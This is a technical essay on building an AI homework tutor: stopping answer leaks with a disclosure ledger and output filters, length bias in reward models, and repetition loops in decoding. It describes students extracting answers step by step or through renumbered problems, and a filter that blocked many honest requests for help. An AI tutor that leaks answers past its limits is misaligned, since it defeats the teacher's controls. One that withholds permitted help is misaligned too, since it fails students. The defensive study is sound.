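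Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them. Much of the gain in practice grades may come from the solutions and the teachers' notes. Withholding is a more plausible reason for the better exam grades compared with GPT Base, because GPT Base's errors hardly seem to have carried over to the exam. But the experiment did not separate the effects of the solutions and the instructions, and students with GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than students with books. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, which might make copying even more tempting.

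*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students, which added AI support to a mathematics practice program. Students with the AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more of them correctly. On a test a week later, the most encouraging gains came when students also had to master one exercise before starting the next, but these gains were only marginally significant. The evidence that a well-designed AI tutor improves later results is therefore still weak.

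### Answers in instalments

A student who doesn't get the answer in one conversation can start another. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) studies students who collect a solution in pieces. Some ask for one step per session, and others ask for a full worked solution to a practice problem that differs from the homework only in its numbers. A checker that searches for the homework's final answer doesn't flag either kind of reply.

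Their defence is a ledger, a record for each student of what the tutor has already disclosed. Software first turns the solution of a problem into a graph of steps. In one example, a bus travels at 54 km per hour for 3 hours and at 41 km per hour for 2 hours, and the fare is 7 cents per km. The solution has two multiplications (162 km and 82 km), an addition (244 km) and a final multiplication (1,708 cents). Before the tutor sends a reply, the software computes which steps the student could now work out:

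C = D ∪ {v : t(v) ∈ M and parents(v) ⊆ C}

D contains the results the tutor has disclosed, and M contains the operations it has demonstrated in worked solutions. t(v) is the operation in step v, and parents(v) are the earlier steps that v needs. C is the smallest set for which the equation holds. The software withholds the reply if C would include the final answer, or more than a fixed share of the steps the student has not yet done alone.

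Suppose the tutor has drafted a full solution to another bus problem with different speeds and times. The problem has the same structure as the homework, so the software links them even though none of the numbers match. M would then contain multiplication and addition, C would include all four steps, and the student would get a guiding question instead of the draft.

In a test with 60 problems and two small 2024 models as tutors, the ledger cut leakage through renumbered problems from 58% to 8% for one model and from 100% to 18% for the other. Simulated honest students still finished 98% of their problems. A check that restarted each session had no effect on renumbered problems, but it did as well as the ledger when students asked for one step per session, where both reduced leakage to 6% and 7%. For these one-step requests, Muttineni and colleagues found an advantage for the ledger only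 in a simulation with longer problems.

Whether the renumbered problem counts as a leak is debatable, because worked examples are a normal way to teach. Pisan and Kadir both allow them. A student who applies the method to new numbers gets some practice, although one who merely swaps the numbers may not understand the method. The teacher has to decide whether to count such problems as leaks, and can use the ledger to enforce either decision.

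### Control outside the model

The ledger acts on a reply after the model has written it, so a student who persuades the model to ignore its instructions still does not get the answer. Kadir applies the same principle with five levels of disclosure, which range from only asking for the student's next step to giving a worked answer. The highest level requires permission from an instructor or the platform. If the tutor's reply breaks the rules for its level, the software replaces it with a prewritten one.

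At least two of three LLM judges flagged 181 of 599 replies from Gemini 3.5. A strict version of this system reduced that number to 0 by replacing 581 of the replies. The average helpfulness score fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. A set of prewritten hints, used without a language model, scored 1.37 and also had no replies flagged by a majority of judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a tutoring prompt and no checks, had 19 flagged replies and scored 1.90. Its prompt left out the solution, but the model was different too, so we can't tell from this comparison whether that omission helped. The result does suggest that a developer should try other models and prompts before accepting the loss of helpfulness from a strict filter.

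Simple rules about words and numbers also fail on unfamiliar kinds of leak. After Kadir revised the rules to fit a set of 200 examples, they caught every leak in it. In a new set, where the leaks were encoded, the rules caught none and an LLM check caught 83%. In a further test that combined the rules with an LLM check, the number of flagged exchanges fell from 42 to 8 out of 480. The real numbers are probably higher, because in a sample of the replies, the panel of LLM judges had flagged only about a tenth of those that at least two of three human raters considered leaks.

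Pisan's tutor for two undergraduate programming courses offers eight levels of help, from encouragement through leading questions to the full solution. Ordinary code sets the highest permitted level from the student's record without reading the student's messages, so a student cannot argue for more help. A detector removes solution code from replies, and an LLM judge checks the risky ones. In the first test, about 77% of replies stayed within the limit.

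Each fix revealed a subtler leak. After a stricter detector stopped the leaks of code fragments, the tutor still named the exact bug in words, such as saying that the student had written "less than or equal" where "less than" was correct. Further changes brought compliance to 100%, but each test had only about two dozen scripted messages, and Pisan had tuned the system on them. Even if the tutor had handled 24 new messages without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 12%.

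### Withholding too much

Measures that prevent leaks can also block legitimate help. In Pisan's first test, the judge sent back 43% of the replies to students who were honestly asking for help, partly because the limit was too low for the tutor to give a useful hint to a student who had already written buggy code. Pisan counts such blocking as a failure, because frustrated students may go to a chatbot that has no limits. The ledger involves the same trade-off. In simulation, a stricter budget cut leakage through requests for single steps from 25% to 14%, but also cut the share of problems that weaker honest students finished from 94% to 86%.

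Real students also follow hints less willingly than the students in benchmarks. Neagu and colleagues had an LLM judge score 9,490 chats from nine datasets on a scale from −1 (the student sets the direction) to +1 (the student takes up the tutor's guidance). The average was 0.75 for MathDial, a set of dialogues with simulated students, but 0.36 and 0.30 for two chatbots that university students used in their courses, both of which were instructed to guide rather than tell.

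Students may ignore a hint because they need a direct answer, not because they are avoiding work. A guiding question can suit someone who has just started on a problem but frustrate someone who has been stuck for hours, and the chat alone often doesn't show which of the two is asking.

A common compromise is to release help gradually. According to The Hechinger Report, the developers of PS2 Pal, a physics tutor at Harvard, told it to reveal only one step at a time and to encourage students to try the problem before it gave the answer. GPT Tutor was similarly prompted to give as little information as possible at first, and was allowed to give more if the student still struggled.

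### Repairing the homework tutor

The homework tutor's prompt now ends with "Do not give the final value, in figures or in words, before the student has found it." The reply "What is 15 divided by 3?" obeys this line and all the others. It is a single short question and does not contain the final value, but it gives away the algebra. The prompt also requires the tutor to say whether a proposed answer is right, so a student can guess numbers until one is correct. The developer could replace the last line with these:

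> Do not give the result of any step before the student has found it, and do not narrow the answer to a few values. When the student proposes an answer, also ask how they got it. The only exception is when the student has tried the same step twice and is still stuck. In that case, show that step and leave the next one to them. If they are stuck on the last step, show a similar one with different numbers instead.

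The question about how the student got the answer is adapted from GPT Tutor's prompt. It makes a lucky guess less useful, though students can still guess. For 3x + 5 = 20, a student who fails twice to remove the 5 now sees 3x = 15 and still has to do the division. The last step has to be an exception because showing it would state the answer.

The tutor may lose count of the student's attempts, so it is safer for the application to count them and add the exception to the prompt only when it applies. The application could also ask the model for a short plan before each reply and show the student only the reply. For a final check, it could search the reply for 15 and 5 and pass any match to an LLM judge.

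The developer then needs one test with simulated students who press for the answer and another with students who try honestly and sometimes get stuck. The second checks that the tutor still helps, since a tutor that replied "Keep trying!" to every message would pass the first.

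## Verbosity: why models write too much and what length instructions do

An AI tutor that never leaks an answer can still fail a student by burying one useful hint in a page of explanation. Many models write more than a simple request needs because their training rewarded long replies, and a length instruction in the prompt has to counteract that training.

### How training rewards extra words

Length bias is the tendency of raters or reward models to score longer responses higher than shorter ones of equal quality. It starts with the people who compare pairs of responses for preference training. A longer response looks more thorough, and checking whether the extra text is useful takes effort. If raters pick the longer response slightly too often, a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward length.

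A reward with two terms shows what follows:

reward = quality + b × number of words

Suppose b is 0.001 and a model can answer a question in two ways:

| Reply | Quality | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.80 | 40 | 0.84 |
| Padded | 0.75 | 200 | 0.95 |

The padded reply is worse but wins, because its 160 extra words earn 0.16 and the lower quality costs only 0.05.

Preference training then amplifies this small advantage. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the probability of a reply y after training:

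P_after(y) ∝ P_before(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If the two replies were equally likely before training and β is 0.05, the trained model chooses the padded one over the concise one 90% of the time. A reward for quality alone would have lowered the padded reply's share from 50% to 27%. Lowering β to 0.02 allows stronger optimisation and raises the padded reply's share from 90% to 99.6%.

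In early chat models, much of the apparent gain from preference training came from longer responses. Singhal and colleagues (2024) trained models with a reward based only on length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper by the data company DatologyAI, reports that this reproduced most of the usual improvement of preference training over instruction tuning.

LLM judges also favor longer replies, so padding can raise a model's score without making its replies better. In the benchmark AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. A length-controlled version from 2024 estimates how much of the judge's preference comes from the difference in length and removes that part. This raised agreement with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better reply, from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase is good evidence that length had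 distorted the scores, although the voters may also have a length bias.

The preference for length can outweigh correctness. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Chiang and Lee with questions whose answers were already in the prompt. Models trained on human feedback did long calculations anyway and often introduced errors. GPT-4, as the judge, tended to prefer long answers even when they were wrong and the short one was right.

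### When the correction goes wrong

Some of the best reward models now have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, a padded version of it and a wrong answer, averaging about 170, 480 and 180 words respectively. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

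An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with unpadded answers but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded, evidently because it rewarded length. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, and could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove length bias and seem to have overcorrected.

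In the two-term reward, for example, a penalty of 0.001 per word would cancel the bonus exactly. A penalty of 0.002 leaves a net loss of 0.001 per word, so a five-word reply of quality 0.77 beats the 40-word reply of quality 0.80.

A correlation measured across all replies can hide the overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models and compared rewards with lengths on AlpacaEval. Across all replies, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among replies to the same question, however, four of the models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. The second result matters more because preference training compares replies to the same question.

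Removing length bias can also strengthen another bias. The same researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, with a reward model and a penalty for each token. These are the results with no penalty and with the largest one:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Score on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

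Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt add length and reward models already score them lower. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

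This experiment changed the weights of one small model, so it does not show that "be brief" in a system prompt has the same effect. Still, it gives developers a reason to measure accuracy and confidence whenever they shorten replies.

### YapBench

Borisov and colleagues measured how much models write when a short answer is enough. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts: 60 with little or no content, such as "42" or a row of dots, 126 simple factual questions, and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient. A reply's YapScore is its length in characters beyond that baseline:

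YapScore = max(0, L − B)

L is the length of the reply and B is the length of the baseline, both in characters. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the baseline is "0", so B is 1. One reply gave the temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit and added a note about pressure and impurities. It was 147 characters long, so its YapScore is 147 − 1 = 146.

The researchers tested 76 models without a system prompt, took the median score in each category, and averaged the three medians to get a YapIndex. These are some of the results, rounded to whole characters:

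| Model | Unclear input | Factual question | Line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| Grok 4 | 129 | 248 | 2 | 126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 196 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Models differ in when they write too much. GPT-5 answered factual questions almost as briefly as possible but wrote far too much when the input was unclear and a short request for clarification would have been enough. Given only the prompt "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on code, where models often surround a single command with headings, explanations and further examples.

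Newer models were only weakly associated with longer replies. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, so release date explains about 4% of the variation, although GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the 76 models in the table, had the lowest index. Reasoning modes had no consistent effect on the visible reply. Switching reasoning on raised Qwen-Plus's index from 267 to 800, lowered DeepSeek V3.2's from 426 to 215, and hardly changed Claude Opus 4.5's.

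YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, so a short wrong answer gets a perfect score. It also measures only models' default behavior. A developer can use it, much like Rana's semantic pressure, to estimate how strong a tendency the length instruction has to overcome.

The baselines are also debatable. The paper lists Gemini 3 Pro's answer to "What is the largest desert in the world?" as an example of verbosity. The model named Antarctica and explained that deserts are defined by low precipitation, not heat. Without that explanation, a reader who expected the Sahara might well think the answer was wrong.

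### Writing more when uncertain

Reply length also varies from question to question, partly with the model's uncertainty. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation. They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long and instructed them to be as concise as possible, using a single phrase if possible. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose.

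By this strict standard, Llama 3 70B was verbose in 14% of its replies and Mistral 7B in 74%. Some replies were vague. When a question asked for the size of a dataset, one model wrote "It is very large" instead of 3,029. Others listed several possibilities in the hope of including the right one, repeated the question, or added details and formatting. (Repetition has further causes of its own.)

Verbose replies were also less accurate. On questions about research papers, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply was 28 percentage points lower for verbose replies than for concise ones. This measure favours longer replies, so the real difference in quality may be larger. Model uncertainty was also higher for verbose replies on all five datasets, as measured by the probabilities of the generated text or by how much repeated answers varied.

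Hard questions probably cause both the errors and the extra words, so cutting the words would not make the answers right. Shortening answers could make things worse by hiding a sign of uncertainty, as in Lamparth's experiment. Zhang and colleagues used verbosity as a signal to pass a question to a stronger model. On the questions about research papers, this lowered the share of verbose answers from 64% with Mistral alone to 16%. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

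### Why exact word counts are hard

A model that generates text token by token has no separate counter. To write exactly 50 words, it must keep track of how many it has written, although its tokens do not match words one to one. It must also plan for the sentence to end on the fiftieth word. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only limited counting before each token.

Small errors add up over a long reply. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of losing count at each word and never recovers. It would meet a 10-word target with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, but a 100-word target 37% of the time and a 500-word target less than 1% of the time.

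Models often miss exact length targets, but usually not by much. In the test by Zhan and colleagues, the average error for targets of 5 to 12 words was 0.7 words with the plain positive wording. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) asked models to answer a varied set of questions at exactly the same lengths as earlier models' answers. GPT-4.1 hit the target 9.7% of the time, with an average error of about 6%.

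Longer targets are harder to hit. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes LIFEBench as combining 360 tasks with ten target lengths, up to 8,192 words or characters, and three kinds of limit: exactly, at most and at least. On the "exactly" tasks, GPT-4.1 hit 4.5% of the targets and missed by 22% on average.

Xie and Lee also tested counting directly by showing eleven models a short sentence and asking how many tokens it contained. In Chinese, average accuracy fell from 99% for one character to 10% for ten. This probably exaggerates the weakness, because they asked for "tokens" but scored characters, and so would have marked a model wrong for counting its actual tokens.

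Their solution is to put the count into the text. The model writes a number before each word, counting down from the target, and software removes the numbers afterwards. A five-word reply might begin as "5 Hello, 4 world! 3 How's 2 everything? 1 Great. 0". The model no longer has to remember the count because it can continue from the last number. These are some of the results, with quality scored from 1 to 10 by an LLM judge:

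| Model | Exact length, plain request | Exact length, countdown | Quality, plain request | Quality, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 74.9% | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% | 63.4% | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.6% | 73.7% | 5.73 | 5.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 40.6% | 3.65 | 3.98 |

The paper's summary says that GPT-4.1 hit the target length more than 95% of the time without losing quality, but the detailed results support neither claim. With the countdown, quality scores fell by about 0.7 points or more for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The countdown also made Qwen3-8B's failures much worse, raising its average error from 23 words to 464. When GPT-4.1 wrote a free draft before the countdown version, it hit the target 66.9% of the time and its quality score rose to 5.33. The draft and the countdown make generation slower and more expensive, so they are worthwhile only if the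 exact length matters.

### Comparing the ways to shorten a reply

"Be concise" is hard to check because it names no length. Zhang's figures of 14% to 74% show that models often write more than a very strict reading of it allows. They don't show how much it helped, because the researchers did not run the same questions without the instruction.

In Zhan's test, 89% of replies kept to a limit of 8 to 12 words, which suggests that a range or a maximum works better than an exact number. A developer with a hard limit can also ask for slightly less. If a model usually misses its target by a few words, asking for 50 will keep most replies under 60. The program in this test checked only the number of words, so the results don't show whether the answers got worse.

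A format instruction can specify what to leave out. For business readers, OpenAI suggests an instruction that limits the reply to 400 words, specifies short paragraphs, and puts the conclusion before the reasoning and caveats. For coding requests, "reply with the command only" would target the headings and explanations that made up much of the excess in YapBench. An example of a short reply can also show what to leave out. The countdown is the only format here with measured results, and it was designed for exact lengths.

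OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* announced a verbosity setting, separate from the prompt's text, with the values low, medium and high. Medium is the default for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI recommends low as a starting point for concise replies. Lower levels tend to shorten replies but set no target length, so a developer can measure how much shorter replies get but can't check whether a particular reply complies.

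The verbosity setting is separate from the reasoning effort setting. *Low* verbosity may leave detailed steps out of the visible answer, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025), but the model can still reason at length beforehand. OpenAI also lists a token cap among its length controls. A cap always holds because the software stops the generation, but it can cut a reply off mid-sentence.

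Training can make short replies the default. DatologyAI trained small models that answer questions about images on data selected for correct, concise answers. Its 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 30 tokens per reply, compared with 1,284 for Qwen3.5-4B, and scored 69.1% to Qwen's 70.4%. It used 35 times less computation per correct answer. DatologyAI sells data selection, so it has an interest in this result. In a second comparison, the model trained on selected data was 14 points more accurate than one of the same size trained on unselected data, and it still used less computation per correct answer. The selection changed more than length, so brevity alone probably does not explain the gain in accuracy.

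A model that gives short replies by default may still fail to follow a request for a particular length. Other methods train models directly to meet a requested length. Hansel (2025), for example, trains a model to write countdown tokens in its output. Xie and Lee describe such methods as nearly exact, but the methods require access to the model's weights and separate training for each task.

### When longer replies are better

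Additional text helps most when the model uses it to work something out. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* separates reasoning from general wordiness and finds that wordiness did not improve accuracy at any model size, while reasoning helped on some tasks. At 2 billion parameters, the model that reasoned at length beat the concise one in four of eight task groups. At 4 billion, it did so in only one, though each model got some questions right that the other got wrong. The two 4-billion-parameter models hardly ever wrote replies of similar length, so the comparison cannot separate the value of reasoning from other differences between them.

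The reader does not always need to see the reasoning. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a hidden plan made most tutors leak far fewer answers without requiring longer replies. A word limit on only the visible reply would keep that benefit, but a limit on everything the model writes could remove it.

Some researchers doubt that a preference for long answers is a mistake. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes most of the advantage long answers have with LLM judges to the extra information they contain. That information may be useful to someone learning about a subject, even if it is a nuisance to someone who asked for a date. Borisov and colleagues accept this, and plan to add prompts for teaching, instructions and careful drafting so that their benchmark does not reward answers that are too short. One long-document benchmark in *LARFT* (2026), a study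 of training models to follow length instructions, penalises a text more for falling short of the requested length than for exceeding it.

### Limiting the tutor's replies

The homework tutor may ask a question of at most 25 words, but its prompt sets no limit for judging an answer or showing a step to a student who is stuck. The developer could add this:

> Keep every reply under 60 words. If you have to cut something, cut explanations first and keep the question to the student.

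The second sentence matters because the shortest way to help with 3x + 5 = 20 is "Subtract 5, then divide by 3," which is well under the limit but leaves the student only the arithmetic. The application should count only the words the student sees, so that the tutor can still plan its reply, and ask for a shorter version if they exceed the limit.

When testing the new lines, the developer should compare leaked answers and wrong verdicts as well as word counts. Some of the test students should propose answers that are almost right, because a tutor that keeps its replies short may say "Yes" or "No" too confidently.

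## Repetition: loops, restatement and stock phrases

In a repetition loop, a model writes the same or nearly the same text over and over within one output, often until it reaches its token limit. In restatement, it repeats something already in the conversation. The homework tutor, for example, might rephrase a hint that did not help or repeat the student's question before answering it. A stock phrase, such as "Great question!" at the start of a reply, may appear only once per conversation, so a developer has to read many conversations to notice it.

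Instructions in the prompt can reduce restatement and stock phrases. They seem to do little against loops, because each repeat makes the next one more likely.

### How a loop sustains itself

Because a model's output joins its context, a sentence that has just appeared twice is more likely to appear a third time, and then more likely still to appear a fourth. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) expresses this with the average probability of the sentence's tokens at its Nth occurrence:

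TP(N) = (1/L) Σᵢ P(wᵢ | N − 1 earlier copies, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

L is the number of tokens in the sentence and wᵢ is the i-th token. Repeating the sentence ten times clearly raised the probability in every model tested, including OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. An earlier study, *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), found that the effect is stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so often.

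Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tracked the effect over 200 repeats in eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the log-odds of the next loop token, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the token's probability. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few repeats and ended between 6 (a probability of 99.8%) and 18, depending on the model.

The chance that a loop survives is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. For a sentence of ten tokens with constant probabilities, it looks like this:

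| Probability of each loop token | One more copy | 20 more copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | Almost 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 82% |

Common sampling settings make it harder for a model to leave a repetition loop. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, a loop token with a probability of at least 0.9 is the only one left, so the software always picks it. If this is true of every token in the repeated sentence, the model cannot leave the loop. In Chen and Wang's test, top-p sampling locked 71% to 100% of the repeated texts in this way, depending on the model, while sampling from the full distribution locked none.

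Text from outside the model can start the same process. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with two speech models in which the researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

Researchers usually attribute this copying to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, observed that during a loop some heads concentrate their attention on a narrow stretch of recent text. Software that saves memory by discarding the tokens that receive the least attention then keeps the repeated text and discards the rest. When the researchers removed the repeated stretch from memory instead, the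 share of looping outputs fell by more than 90 percentage points, though this was on a benchmark they had designed to cause loops.

### Training data or the trained network?

Researchers disagree about why language models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes the two positions. One attributes the tendency to repetition in the training data, and the other to the trained network and its copying circuits. The best evidence for the first is a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 models on texts sorted by how repetitive they were. More repetitive training text led to more repetitive output, and output improved when they kept the model from attending to repeated words during training.

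Vera Zúñiga tested whether 17 existing models end up repeating a single token forever. Starting from each of 96 random pairs of tokens, a program kept adding the most probable next token given only the last two. Pythia-160M ended up repeating one token from 43% of the starting pairs. GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size trained on the same collection of text, did so from only 5%, so training text and model size together don't determine the result.

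This is weak evidence against the data explanation, as Vera Zúñiga accepts. The two models also differ in their training schedules and in other ways, and a nine-token prompt can completely change the result of this test. The explanations are compatible too, since a network learns to copy by training on data in which copying helps it predict the text.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues trained a small network to find routes through a graph. When only one training example in 1,000 was a pure loop, the network's probability of continuing a loop rose towards 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

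### Loops in reasoning models

Better training data and larger models had made loops less common, but loops returned with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, at temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) appeared at least 20 times.

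All the models looped at low temperatures. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped 76% of the time, and the 32B version 37%. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, did so in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

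Their graph task shows how such errors could produce a loop. At a junction with five paths, the training examples take the correct path 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn, but the correct path is hard to identify. A network that cannot tell the five paths apart spreads the 70% evenly, giving each path 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding chooses it at every visit.

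Something similar seems to happen in real reasoning. On one AIME problem about pairs of letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept deriving the same simple fact, then repeated one statement endlessly. When QwQ-32B continued from the text just before that final loop, it made progress.

The second kind of error can occur even without a hard step. When five paths were equally good, the network slightly preferred one or two and kept the same preferences on later visits. Greedy decoding therefore kept taking the same wrong paths and reached the goal only 44% of the time. At every higher temperature tested, the success rate was about 99%. Training on examples that favoured untried paths also removed the greedy loops.

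Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. They separated loops of digits from loops of statements. These are some of their results for models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of statements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14% | 36% |
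| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4% | 0.3% |

Loops of statements are mainly a problem of reasoning models. They are a clearer failure than loops of digits, because a correct long division can also produce recurring digits. A model that cannot solve a problem but does not stop first tries the same idea in new sentences, and only later repeats itself word for word.

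Duan and colleagues found no clear link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis. But in their results for the distilled Qwen models, the total looping rate falls from 62% at 7B to 50% at 32B. The rate hardly changes across the three sizes of Qwen3, so size may matter mostly when a small model is trained to imitate a much larger one.

Developers usually respond to loops by raising the temperature. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for R1, and Qwen advises against greedy decoding for Qwen3. In the same paper, a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off produced no loops at any temperature tested. But a higher temperature doesn't correct the errors in learning. In one version of the graph task, the network's routes at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner,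 and Duan's digit loops persisted at that temperature. Loops are still a problem in recent models. *Jais 3* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centred models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes a training stage added specifically to counter them.

### The repetition penalty

Software can also act on the logits just before it picks a token. The most common method is the repetition penalty, which changes the logit z of every token that has already appeared:

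z′ = z/θ if z ≥ 0, and z′ = z · θ if z < 0

θ is a number slightly above 1. Suppose the model is about to repeat a word with a logit of 5.0, and the best new word has a logit of 4.5. With θ at 1.15, the repeated word drops to 5.0/1.15, or 4.35, and the new word wins under greedy decoding. In general, the order reverses if the gap between the two logits is smaller than z(1 − 1/θ), which is 0.65 here.

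Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out a flaw in this formula. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so the position of zero is arbitrary, but the penalty depends on it anyway. In all three rows below, the repeated word starts with a probability of 62% against the new one:

| Logits of repeated and new word | After a penalty of 1.15 | Probability of repeated word |
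|---|---|---|
| 5.0 and 4.5 | 4.35 and 4.5 | 46% |
| 15.0 and 14.5 | 13.04 and 14.5 | 19% |
| −1.0 and −1.5 | −1.15 and −1.5 | 59% |

The same setting can therefore be strong in one model and weak in another. Presence and frequency penalties avoid this flaw because they subtract from a token's score instead of dividing it. The presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount if the token has already appeared, and the frequency penalty subtracts more each time it appears.

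A repetition penalty also penalizes repetition that the text needs. JSON, for example, uses the same brackets, commas and quotation marks throughout. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produce JSON for 200 real specifications, and 97% of the outputs were valid without a penalty, 95.5% with a penalty of 1.1, and 23% with 1.3. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage in Gemma 4 E4B. A penalty of 1.15 did not affect the model's code, but with a penalty of 1.30, 22 of 30 attempts at a Rust program ran to the length limit. The code became increasingly broken, and the model replaced a real command, "writeln!", with an invented one, "writable!". It also garbled a refusal, writing "I cannot help with thus" instead of "I cannot help with that".

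A weak penalty avoids most of this damage but leaves many loops in place. In ten of the eleven models in Chen and Wang's test, a weak penalty left between 31% and 99% of the repeated texts locked in a loop.

### DRY

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", targets repeated sequences instead of repeated tokens. If the tutor once wrote "What could you subtract from both sides?" and has now written "What could you subtract from both", DRY lowers the logit of "sides", the word that would continue the repeat. All other words keep their logits. The amount it subtracts is

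penalty = λ · bⁿ⁻ᵃ

where n is the number of matching tokens, a is the length allowed without a growing penalty, and λ and b set the strength. With the usual values in the program llama.cpp (λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2), six matching tokens lead to a penalty of 7.5, and ten lead to a penalty of 70. Tokens such as line breaks, colons and quotation marks end a match, which protects lists and other formats that repeat by design.

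*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the next token extended a repeated sequence of at least four tokens. On three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the rate was 12.4% without any control, 8.3% with a repetition penalty and 6.5% with DRY. Randomly changing the logits as often as DRY does had almost no effect, so DRY's matching of repeated sequences evidently matters.

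Chen and Wang found that DRY's protection of formats lets some loops through. If a loop never has more than seven tokens between one line break, colon or quotation mark and the next, the penalty cannot exceed 7.5, however long the loop lasts. All 199 loops that survived DRY in their tests on six models were of this kind. They added a second penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 outputs such as tables and JSON, this reduced loops from 167 with DRY alone to 34, and none of the 34 ran to the length limit.

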